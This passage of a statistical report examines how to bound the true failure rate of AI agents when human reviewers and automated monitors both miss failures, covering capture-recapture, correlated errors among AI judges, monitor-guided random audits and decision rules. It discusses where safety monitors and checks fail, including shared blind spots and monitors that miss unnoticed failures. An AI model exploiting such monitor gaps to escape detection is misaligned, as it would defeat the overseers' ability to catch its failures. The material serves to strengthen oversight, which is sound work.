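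Matching errors and false alarms usually make the estimate too high. If the two teams described some failures so differently that the company recognised only 40 matches instead of 48, it would estimate 120 failures. If each list also contained five false alarms that the other lacked, the estimate would be 85 × 65 / 48, or about 115. The company can reduce both kinds of error by rechecking its records, but it is much harder to find out whether the reviewers catch failures independently.

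### A test with a known answer

Anthropic's study of 1,053 planted commands shows how well the method works, because the true total is known. Its testers and its automated check act as the two reviewers. Anthropic published enough counts to fill in the whole table by subtraction:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester denied | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
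| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The estimates below are this report's calculations, not Anthropic's. An analyst with only the two lists of caught commands would not know about the 110 that both reviewers missed. Multiplying the lengths of the two lists and dividing by the number of commands on both gives an estimated total of 143 × 937 / 137 = 978 commands, including 35 that both reviewers missed.

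The estimated total is only 7% too low, because the check alone caught most of the commands. But the estimate accounts for fewer than a third of the commands that both reviewers missed. The usual 95% interval for the total, roughly 950 to 1,010, excludes the true value, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the shortfall.

The **odds ratio** measures how far the two reviewers are from independence, and equals 1 if they are independent. Among commands that testers denied, the check blocked 137 and allowed 6, odds of about 23 to 1. Among commands that testers approved, it blocked 800 and allowed 110, or about 7 to 1. The odds ratio is therefore 3.1. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 7.3, because testers alone caught only six commands.

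The dependence probably arose because some commands looked more dangerous than others to both people and the check. Fatigue probably didn't cause it, since testers caught fewer commands late in a session but the check's block rate stayed flat. Real failures may vary even more in how obvious they are, because the planted commands were all supposed to be clearly dangerous.

### Why the estimate is usually too low

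Suppose agents produce 100 obvious failures and 100 subtle ones. Two reviewers each catch 90% of the obvious failures and 10% of the subtle ones. They work independently, so within each type, one reviewer catching a failure doesn't change the chance that the other catches it.

| | Obvious | Subtle | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Found by each reviewer | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Found by both | 81 | 1 | 82 |
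| Missed by both | 1 | 81 | 82 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 100 | 122 |

The formula gives 122 instead of 200 when applied to all failures together. Each reviewer's list consists mostly of obvious failures, so each reviewer appears to catch 82% of failures when checked against the other's list, but actually catches only half of all failures. This can happen even if the reviewers never talk to each other or copy each other's work.

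The formula works within each type, so the company could apply it to each type separately. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) develops this approach, which requires independence only among cases with the same recorded characteristics. But the estimate for subtle failures depends on a single match. With two matches it would be 50, and with none the formula would give no answer. The company would also have to know which characteristics make a failure hard to see.

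Software engineers have tried using the method to estimate how many defects remain in a document after several people have inspected it. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the models substantially underestimated the number of defects.

Reviewers can also depend on each other directly. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* points out that the hospital doctors who record a diagnosis are often also responsible for reporting it to other registers. A case in one source is then more likely to be in the others, which makes the estimate of total cases too low. The same would happen if the company's second team could see which sessions the first had flagged.

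Dependence in the opposite direction makes the estimate too high. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) notes that this can happen when two medical tests detect different kinds of patient. If one of the company's reviewers specialised in security and the other in calculations, their lists would barely overlap, even if together they found nearly everything.

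### From a single estimate to a range

An analyst who doubts independence can assume a range for the odds ratio instead. Rearranging its definition gives

Missed by both = odds ratio × (found only by the first) × (found only by the second) / (found by both).

For Anthropic's test, this is about 35 times the odds ratio (800 × 6 / 137). For the invented company, it is 8 times the odds ratio (32 × 12 / 48).

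| Odds ratio | Anthropic's test: missed by both | Anthropic's test: total | Invented company: missed by both | Invented company: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 978 | 8 | 100 |
| 3.1 | 110 | 1,053 | 25 | 117 |
| 5 | 175 | 1,118 | 40 | 132 |

An odds ratio between 1 and 5 gives 35 to 175 commands that both reviewers missed, which includes the true number, 110. This isn't a fair test of the odds ratio range, since it's easy to choose one that works when you already know the answer.

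Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, used bounds of this kind to estimate how many people inject drugs in Brussels. They argue that researchers often know roughly how two lists depend on each other, even when they can't defend exact independence. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, stress that researchers can't test this knowledge using the lists alone, because models that fit the lists equally well can imply arbitrarily different totals. They think researchers who can't justify any assumption about the missing cases should publish no estimate.

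Even without an estimate, the company learns that the sessions contained at least 92 failures, because its second team found 12 new ones. This assumes that none of the 92 were false alarms. If the company assigned review by lottery, the lower bound on the month's true failure rate rises from 0.8% to 0.92%. If it also assumes that the two teams tend to miss the same failures, the odds ratio is at least 1 and the lower bound rises to 1%.

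Lowering the upper bound requires a stronger assumption. Assuming an odds ratio of at most 5 lowers the bound from 1.6% to 1.32%. Assuming only that the ratio is at most 8.5 leaves the bound at 1.6%, so the second team does not lower it. The odds ratio is about 21 in the example with obvious and subtle failures.

The company could measure the odds ratio by giving both teams the same planted failures, as Anthropic in effect did with its testers and its check. But if real failures vary more than planted ones in how easy they are to notice, their odds ratio may well be higher.

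### When the company can't match the two lists

Sometimes the analyst knows how many failures each reviewer found in each batch of work but not which ones they both found. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, show that an estimate is still possible. Batches with more failures tend to give both reviewers higher counts, so the covariance of the counts (how strongly they rise and fall together) can replace the overlap:

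Average failures per batch = (first reviewer's average × second reviewer's average) / covariance.

If batches average 10 failures and the two reviewers catch 70% and 40% of them, their counts average 7 and 4, with a covariance of 2.8. The formula gives 7 × 4 / 2.8 = 10. In Gadrich and Katriel's simulations with these values, the estimate typically differed from its average by about 2.5 with 100 batches and by 1.0 with 500.

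The method assumes that the number of failures per batch follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its average. Agent failures may be more clustered, for example because a faulty update affects only some batches. If the variance were 20 instead of 10, the covariance would double and the estimate would fall to 5. A company that records session numbers can avoid this assumption by matching the lists.

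### A monitor that caught everything employees reported

In March 2026, OpenAI described a similar comparison in *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*. An AI monitor, then running on GPT-5.4 Thinking, covered 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic. It flagged everything that employees had independently reported, as well as behaviour nobody had reported.

This is good evidence that the monitor catches most of the failures employees can notice, though the strength of the evidence depends on the number of reports. If employees had reported 30 failures, a monitor that misses 10% of such failures would have about a 4% chance of catching them all. If the monitor's additional flags were correct, they also show that employees' reports miss some failures.

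The comparison can't show how many failures the employees and the monitor both missed. Employees reported nothing that the monitor had missed, so the Lincoln-Petersen estimate of failures missed by both is zero. Allowing for dependence between them doesn't change the estimate, because it only multiplies zero by an odds ratio.

Suppose a monitor flags 100 real failures, and employees report 20 of them and no others. The formula gives an estimate of 100 failures in total. The records would be the same if there were another 400 failures that neither the employees nor the monitor could recognise.

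Verification bias is a concern here too. Like Anthropic's check, OpenAI's monitor may be better at catching failures that people notice than other failures, but nobody can calculate the difference from employees' reports. OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses on open-ended traffic, meaning ordinary work where nobody knows in advance which failures are there.

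### What three reviewers can reveal

With three reviewers, an analyst can estimate the true failure rate even if every reviewer also raises false alarms. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes the classic method. The analyst starts with a guess about which sessions contain failures, such as the majority opinion, and calculates each reviewer's error rates as if the guess were right. The analyst then uses those rates to calculate a new probability of failure for each session, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

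*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) explains why two reviewers are too few to estimate the true failure rate from their flags alone. Each reviewer has an unknown catch rate and an unknown false-alarm rate, so with the true failure rate there are five unknowns, but the flags give only three independent numbers. With three reviewers, there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers. Capture-recapture works with two reviewers because it assumes there are no false alarms, which removes two unknowns.

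The method requires the reviewers' errors to be independent once we know whether a session contains a failure. Two reviewers' flags can then rise and fall together only because both respond to real failures. Let J be a reviewer's catch rate minus their false-alarm rate. Ameur and colleagues give the covariance between reviewers 1 and 2 as

c₁₂ = θ(1 − θ)J₁J₂.

The other two pairs have equations of the same form. A fourth equation uses T, the average product of all three reviewers' deviations from their own average flag rates:

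T = θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ)J₁J₂J₃.

If every reviewer is better than chance, dividing T by the square root of c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃ cancels all three Js and leaves (1 − 2θ) / √(θ(1 − θ)). The result depends only on θ, so the analyst can solve for θ.

Walter and Irwig apply the three-reviewer model to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three readers looked for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. At least one reader reported it in 179 men, but all three did in only 34. The model's estimates are 5.4% for the true share of men with thickening and 24%, 36% and 25% for the readers' miss rates. The standard error of the 5.4% is 2.3 percentage points, so even if the readers' errors are independent, the true share could be from about 1% to 10%.

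Two reviewers can also be enough if they check two groups of work with different failure rates. That gives six independent numbers from which to estimate six unknowns, but each reviewer's error rates must be the same in both groups. The company could compare routine sessions with risky ones, but the estimate would be wrong if failures in risky sessions are harder to spot.

### Reviewers that share blind spots

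Walter and Irwig warn that clinicians with similar training tend to misjudge the same patients. Their agreement then counts in the model as evidence that they are right, so the model underestimates their error rates. It may even estimate a higher error rate for a better reviewer because that reviewer disagrees with them.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that 1% of the company's sessions contain a failure, but three AI reviewers can't distinguish half of those sessions from failure-free ones. Their flags would look exactly as if only 0.5% of sessions contained a failure, so the model would fit perfectly and, with enough data, estimate 0.5%. A fourth reviewer would provide extra data to test the model, but the test wouldn't reveal the error if that reviewer had the same blind spot.

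Blind spots like this are a realistic concern for AI reviewers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their errors had an average correlation (ρ) of 0.56. By a standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) for n judges, the three provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

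Using models from different companies did little to make errors less correlated. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to agree more when both are wrong, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine older models on whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some of these items may have been ambiguous, since the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people. But Kohli found that item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. Dawid and Skene's method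 and weighting judges by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters.

Ameur and colleagues suggest allowing for a limited amount of dependence between judges. In one of their simulated examples, the true success rate was 52.5%, and the three-judge estimate that assumed independence was 50.2%. Allowing for as much dependence as the simulation contained gave a range of 41.3% to 59.7%. As Chen and colleagues also conclude, the limit on dependence has to come from evidence outside the three judges, such as sessions that people have labelled.

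A company can at least choose reviewers that differ more from each other. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller models with downloadable weights. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five smaller models raised that to 3.8. A weaker reviewer may therefore reveal more about what a strong reviewer misses than a second strong reviewer would.

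Capture-recapture can badly undercount the failures that both reviewers miss, even when their errors are only weakly correlated. The errors of Anthropic's testers and its check had a correlation of only about 0.09 (calculated from the published counts), but an estimate that assumed independence would put the number of commands both missed at 35, when it was actually 110.

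## Which audits and records narrow the bounds most for their cost?

The invented company's log and its floors on the catch rate put the true failure rate between 0.22% and 3.08%, including sampling error. The company can pay for further observations, but they don't all move the same end of that range:

| Option | Extra work | Range for the true failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Log and floors only | None | 0.22% to 3.08% |
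| Plant failures in carefully reviewed work | 200 planted failures | 0.22% to 3.03% |
| Plant failures in unreviewed work | 200 planted failures | 0.22% to 2.74% |
| Second team repeats the careful reviews | 10,000 reviews | 0.24% to 3.08% |
| Assign the existing reviews by lottery | None | 0.65% to 1.9% |
| Random audit that catches everything | 1,000 audits | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| Random audit that may miss a fifth | 1,000 audits | 0.5% to 2.3% |

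Planted failures show what reviewers catch, so they can only lower the upper bound on the failure rate. A second team finds extra failures, which raises the lower bound. The lottery and the random audit move both bounds because they select sessions for close review at random.

### Auditing sessions at random

Suppose experts thoroughly re-examine a random 1,000 of the month's 100,000 sessions and find 10 failures. The estimated true failure rate is 1.0%, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. This estimate needs no floors for the original reviewers and doesn't depend on whether they concentrated on risky work.

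Experts also miss failures. If they catch at least 80% of them, the 10 they found imply between 10 and 12.5 actual failures, so the estimate is between 1.0% and 1.25% before sampling error. A larger audit reduces the sampling error but does not narrow this range.

The company can estimate the failure rate more precisely with the same number of audits by skipping sessions that already have a confirmed failure on record. If 1% of sessions fail, drawing the audits only from the 99,750 sessions without a confirmed failure reduces the standard error from 0.31 to 0.27 percentage points, about as much as a third more audits would.

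The company can also audit only the unreviewed sessions, which it knows least about. Without the 2% floor for these sessions, the upper bound was 41.66%. If the company audits 1,000 of them and finds 10 failures, at most about 730 of the 40,000 failed. The overall upper bound then falls to about 2.4%, before accounting for sampling error in the other groups.

### When failures are rare

Random audits must cover many sessions to give a tight bound when failures are rare. If a share θ of sessions fail, the chance that an audit of n sessions finds no failures is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives θ ≈ 3/n, so an audit that finds no failures shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3/n.

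An audit of 1,000 sessions that finds no failures bounds the failure rate at about 0.3%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company would need to audit 30,000 sessions and find no failures. At ten minutes per session, that would take 5,000 hours. Even if the true rate were 1 in 20,000, half the limit, an audit of that size would find no failures only 22% of the time.

### Letting a monitor choose the sessions

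If an automated monitor already gives each session a suspicion score, the company can audit suspicious sessions more often and correct for having done so:

1. Score every session.
2. Give each session an audit probability that rises with its score but never falls below a fixed minimum.
3. Draw the sessions at random with those probabilities, and log the probabilities.
4. Count each failure found as 1 divided by the probability of auditing that session.

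Statisticians call the last step **inverse-probability weighting**. A failure found in a session that had a 5% chance of being audited counts as 20 failures, because on average 19 others like it went unaudited.

Suppose the month has 1,000 failures, and the monitor gives high scores to 5,000 sessions that contain 800 of them:

| Score | Sessions | Audit probability | Audits | Failures found | Weight | Estimated failures |
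|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5,000 | 5% | 250 | 40 | 20 | 800 |
| Low | 95,000 | 0.8% | 760 | 2 | 125 | 250 |
| All | 100,000 | | 1,010 | 42 | | 1,050 |

The estimate is 1.05%. Without the weights, it would have been 42 divided by 1,010, or 4.2%. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that simple averages of selectively audited cases can stay wrong even with unlimited audits, because the decision to audit depends on signs that also predict the outcome.

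The standard error of this design is 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for a simple random audit of the same size. The random audit would need about 2,400 sessions to be as precise. But most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring sessions, where the estimate depends on two failures. An interval that allows for such small counts runs from about 0.7% to 1.8%, so using the monitor's scores has mainly raised the lower end.

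Every session needs a minimum probability of being audited because the monitor misses some failures. If the company never audited low-scoring sessions, the estimate would settle at 800 failures however many audits it ran. But the minimum can also be too low. At 0.05%, one failure found in a low-scoring session would count as 2,000 failures and add two percentage points to the estimated failure rate.

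*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) deals with the same problem in tests of language models that rarely fail. It concentrates its tests where failures are likely but mixes in some from the ordinary distribution, which keeps the weights bounded.

This helps much less with showing that failures are rare. Suppose only 10 sessions in the month failed, and the company finds 8 of those failures by auditing the 1,000 highest-scoring sessions. It still has to sample the other 99,000, and finding no failures in a sample of 1,000 would be consistent with almost 300 missed failures.

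How much a score helps depends on how well it predicts errors. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested several designs on models that classify images and records. In one, they sorted items into groups, gave each group its share of the audits, and favoured suspicious items within each group. For a model that misread about 1% of handwritten digits, 100 audits chosen this way gave an estimate as precise as about 900 random ones. On a small set of breast cancer records, choosing by score alone was slightly less efficient than choosing at random (0.92 times as efficient), and adding the groups raised this to 1.65. On another set of digits, adding the groups lowered the efficiency from 3.44 to 2.20.

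Ao and colleagues give example prices of $0.01 for a model's score and $0.20 for a human review. At those prices, scoring all 100,000 sessions would cost the company $1,000 and save about 1,400 reviews worth less than $300. Scoring saves money overall once a review costs more than about $0.70, and an expert's review of a long agent session surely does. At $10 per review, the company would save about $13,000 after paying for the scores. A company that already runs a monitor gets the scores at no extra cost.

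Ao and colleagues also point out that one human judgement can sometimes serve several comparisons. If two versions of an agent attempt the same task, an expert only has to establish the right answer once for the company to grade both.

### Predictions and the best audit probabilities

The weighted estimate uses only the audited sessions. Ameur and colleagues use an **augmented estimator**, which also includes a prediction for every session:

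Estimated θ = average over all sessions of [m + (R/φ)(Y − m)].

Here m is the predicted probability of failure, φ is the audit probability, R is 1 if the session was audited and 0 otherwise, and Y is 1 if the audit found a failure and 0 otherwise. Every session contributes its prediction, and audited sessions also contribute a weighted correction for the prediction's error.

Suppose a poor model predicts that 10% of the high-scoring sessions and none of the low-scoring ones fail, for a total of 500 failures. In the 250 audited high-scoring sessions, the model predicted 25 failures and the experts found 40. Each of these audits represents 20 sessions, so the correction is 15 × 20 = 300. In the audited low-scoring sessions, the experts found 2 failures where the model predicted none. Each of these audits represents 125 sessions, so the correction is 2 × 125 = 250. The estimated total is again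 500 + 300 + 250 = 1,050.

Bad predictions don't bias the estimate as long as the audit probabilities are known and the model never uses a session's own audit result to predict that session. Good predictions reduce the sampling error, but not by much when failures are rare. Even with the correct failure rate for each group, the company's standard error would fall only from 0.20 to 0.19 points, because knowing that a session has a 16% chance of failure leaves most of the uncertainty about whether it failed.

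Ameur and colleagues also derive the audit probabilities that minimise the sampling error for a given budget:

φ = λσ, but never below the minimum or above 1,

where σ = √(m(1 − m)) measures how uncertain a session's outcome is, and λ is set so that the audits fit the budget. For rare failures, σ is close to the square root of the failure probability. In the example, high-scoring sessions fail 76 times as often as low-scoring ones, but the rule audits them only about eight times as often. A company that audited in direct proportion to risk would have a standard error of 0.31 points, exactly what it would get by ignoring the scores, because it would audit too few of the sessions where missed failures have large weights.

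The rule requires predictions that the company doesn't have at the start, so Ameur and colleagues suggest a small random pilot audit to estimate σ, followed by a second wave that uses the rule.

Their simulations support random auditing more strongly than they support the elaborate allocation. In the comparison of four agents, reusing one pair of error rates gave errors of up to 24.5 percentage points, while both audited estimators had a bias below 0.3 points. In another simulation, correcting for error rates within each of the 48 categories of work left an average error of 19 points with 600 labelled sessions and 8 points with 4,800. Auditing a random 12% of the new sessions reduced the error to about 2 points.

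Choosing audits by uncertainty added little. Auditing every session with equal probability gave a variance 7.7% above the best possible. The pilot design's variance was 7.6% above the best possible with 20,000 sessions, 3.8% with 100,000 and 1.8% with 500,000. Uncertainty may have varied little between sessions in that simulation. All these results come from partly or fully simulated data, with expert labels treated as correct.

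*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a similar result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a test where the model answered 80.5% of questions correctly. The study grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence and checked 200 of them. The typical error was 2.46 percentage points when each group got its proportional share of the checks and 2.41 with the best possible allocation. Checking equal numbers from every group raised the error to 4.56 points because it used too many checks on small groups. A company whose failures are common can therefore use proportional shares, while optimizing the allocation is worthwhile for rare failures that the monitor predicts well.

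### Looking at the results before the audit ends

A 95% interval is reliable if the company calculates it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. A manager who recalculates it after every session and stops when the result looks decisive is more likely to get an interval that misses the true rate, because each check adds another chance of error. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 sessions each. In only 53.5% of those audits did ordinary 95% intervals contain the true rate at every check.

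Their alternative, a **confidence sequence**, did so in 99.5%. It works like a series of bets. For each possible failure rate, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on every session that the rate is wrong. If the rate is right, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The interval contains every rate whose gambler currently has less than $20, so the company can check it as often as it likes.

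The intervals are wider in return. The stakes also have to stay below the minimum audit probability, so a very low minimum makes the intervals narrow slowly. The true failure rate has to stay constant, so the company must start again whenever it updates the agent. If managers need to look at the results only four times, they could instead plan those looks in advance and use ordinary 98.75% intervals.

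*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines a confidence sequence with audits guided by AI judges. On data about which chatbot answers people prefer, this method needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. This saving is useful for measuring preferences, but an interval that wide would give almost no information about a failure rate near 1%.

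### Randomising the reviews a company already does

The lottery in the table adds no reviewing time, but it takes careful reviewers away from risky work. The company can avoid most of this loss by giving risky sessions a higher chance of careful review. Suppose staff consider 10,000 of the month's sessions risky. If each of those had a 50% chance of careful review and each of the other 90,000 had a chance of about 5.6%, the company would still do 10,000 careful reviews, half of them on risky work. Inverse-probability weighting would correct for the unequal chances.

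An audit by ordinary reviewers can give an upper bound on the failure rate only if we know the minimum share of failures they catch. If they catch at least 50%, the upper bound is twice the lower bound, before sampling error. With experts who catch at least 80%, it is only 1.25 times the lower bound. Ordinary reviews are good value while sampling error is the main source of uncertainty. Once it no longer is, the company gains more from making a few of the reviews more thorough.

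### Logging what reviewers looked at

A log of which files a reviewer opened, and for how long, costs almost nothing once the software records it, and it can show that a review barely happened. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company that was trying to double its output with AI. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a comment written by a person fell proportionally more, from about 39% to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed near 50%.

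Better records of effort can widen the bounds. Suppose the invented company finds that reviewers never opened half of the 50,000 sessions marked as lightly reviewed, and that 10 of the 150 recorded failures came from that half. The assumed minimum share of failures caught in those sessions drops from 10% to the 2% used for unreviewed work, and the upper bound rises from 2.66% to 3.06%. The old bound was too low because it was based on reviews that never happened. If a test then showed that reviewers who do open a session catch at least 20% of failures, instead of the assumed 10%, the upper bound would fall to 2.36%.

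The company could also have a model grade every transcript, as in the method Chen and colleagues developed for missing customer ratings. They advise asking the model about the quality of the outcome and avoiding details that affect whether a rating exists. For agents, this means asking whether the work is correct, not whether it looks risky, because apparent risk influences which work gets reviewed. Their sensitivity analysis widens the range as the grades are allowed to depend more on whether a rating exists.

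### Repairs, complaints and other later outcomes

Some failures are discovered later, through a repair, a complaint or an outage. Each confirmed failure that the company hadn't already recorded raises the lower bound by one failure. A lack of complaints lowers the upper bound only if the company knows what share of failures lead to complaints. Recent months look better than they were because their failures have had less time to surface, so the company should compare counts taken the same length of time after each month.

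Later outcomes can also mislead because they depend on activity as well as failure. He and colleagues found that developers opened a bug fix within seven days of merging a change labelled as written by AI 5.3 percentage points more often than after merging their other changes. The difference could reflect greater activity rather than worse code.

The researchers then repeated the analysis with a placebo outcome, one that bad code shouldn't affect. They found that developers were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature. The two effects differed by 0.3 points after seven days and 0.6 after fourteen, well within what chance would produce. Developers were apparently just busier after merging AI-written changes.

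This doesn't show that the code was equally good, because a modest increase in repairs is still possible. The seven-day difference has a 95% interval of roughly −1.8 to 2.4 points (calculated from the published estimate and p-value). The researchers call the evidence suggestive because they couldn't tell whether a fix concerned the same files as the earlier change. A company that logs which session caused each repair would have much better evidence for little extra effort.

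### When auditors disagree

An audit's accuracy depends on how well the auditors judge what counts as a failure. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, had agents solve arithmetic problems with a calculator that sometimes gave wrong results. Two people independently read 40 randomly chosen records of the agents' work. Both agreed with the automatic grading of the final answer every time, but they often disagreed about whether the agent had checked its calculations (kappa 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

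Percent agreement can hide this. In a separate review, one of the researchers agreed with an automatic detector of such checks in 67 of 81 cases, or 83%. But the researcher found no check in 75 of the 81, so a detector that never reported a check would have agreed 93% of the time. Rare failures make the problem worse. Two auditors who each flag 1% of sessions, and never flag the same one, still agree on 98% of sessions.

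Auditors' false alarms take fairly little work to correct. If auditors wrongly flag 0.5% of failure-free sessions, about 5 of the 10 failures in the company's audit could be mistakes, and the lower bound before sampling error falls from 1.0% to 0.5%. As with the company's log, rechecking the flagged sessions would remove most of these mistakes. Rechecking matters even more when the weights are large, because a single false alarm in a low-scoring session would add 125 failures to the estimate.

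Auditors should also work without seeing the monitor's verdict. In the review of the detector, the researcher could see the automatic labels and, for 67 of the 90 records, confirmed all of a record's labels in one step. Adeniji and colleagues acknowledge that this favours agreement. An auditor who trusts the monitor in the same way will repeat its mistakes and miss the failures the audit was meant to find.

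### Deciding with a range

If the whole range is on one side of the company's limit, a narrower range wouldn't change the decision. Otherwise, the company needs a rule for choosing without knowing the true rate.

Suppose an agent saves $20 per session compared with having people do the work, and each failure costs $1,000. The agents are then worth keeping if fewer than 2% of sessions fail. The range from the log and the floors, 0.25% to 2.66% before sampling error, includes that limit:

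| Monthly result | If the true rate is 0.25% | If the true rate is 2.66% |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the agents | Gain of $1.75 million | Loss of $0.66 million |
| Withdraw them | $0 | $0 |

Under the worst-case rule, or **maximin**, the company picks the option whose worst result is best. Here it would withdraw the agents, since $0 is better than a loss of $0.66 million. In this kind of choice, it would withdraw them whenever the upper bound is above the limit, however much it might gain by keeping them.

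Under **minimax regret**, the company chooses the option with the smallest worst-case regret, which is how far the result could fall short of the best option's. If the company keeps the agents, its largest regret is $0.66 million. If it withdraws them, its largest regret is the $1.75 million it could have gained, so it keeps them. In this case, the company keeps the agents whenever the limit is above the middle of the range, about 1.46%.

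Manski shows that minimax regret can also favour a mixture. Under his formula, the company would use agents for 73% of its work and people for the rest, which reduces the largest possible regret to about $0.48 million. This assumes that every failure costs about the same. If a single failure could ruin the company, the average cost would be a poor guide and the worst-case rule would be easier to defend.

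Manski objects to the common practice of deciding by a significance test, because the test fixes the chance of one kind of error without accounting for the losses from either kind. Suppose the company audits 1,000 sessions perfectly and keeps the agents unless the failure rate is significantly above 2%. If the true rate is 2.5%, keeping them costs $500,000 a month, and the company would keep them about 77% of the time, for an expected loss of about $380,000. Keeping them only if the audit finds 20 failures or fewer would reduce the expected loss to about $90,000. Under that rule the company would sometimes withdraw agents worth keeping, but at a true rate of 1.5% the expected loss from doing so is only about $40,000.

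More data is worth buying if it could change the decision and costs less than the mistake it might prevent. At $10 a session, an audit of 2,000 sessions costs $20,000. If it finds 20 failures and may have missed a fifth of all failures in those sessions, the upper end of the interval is about 1.9%. That is below the 2% limit, so the decision under both rules would be to keep the agents. If the true rate is very close to 2%, even a large audit probably won't show which side of the limit it is on, but the wrong choice would then cost little.
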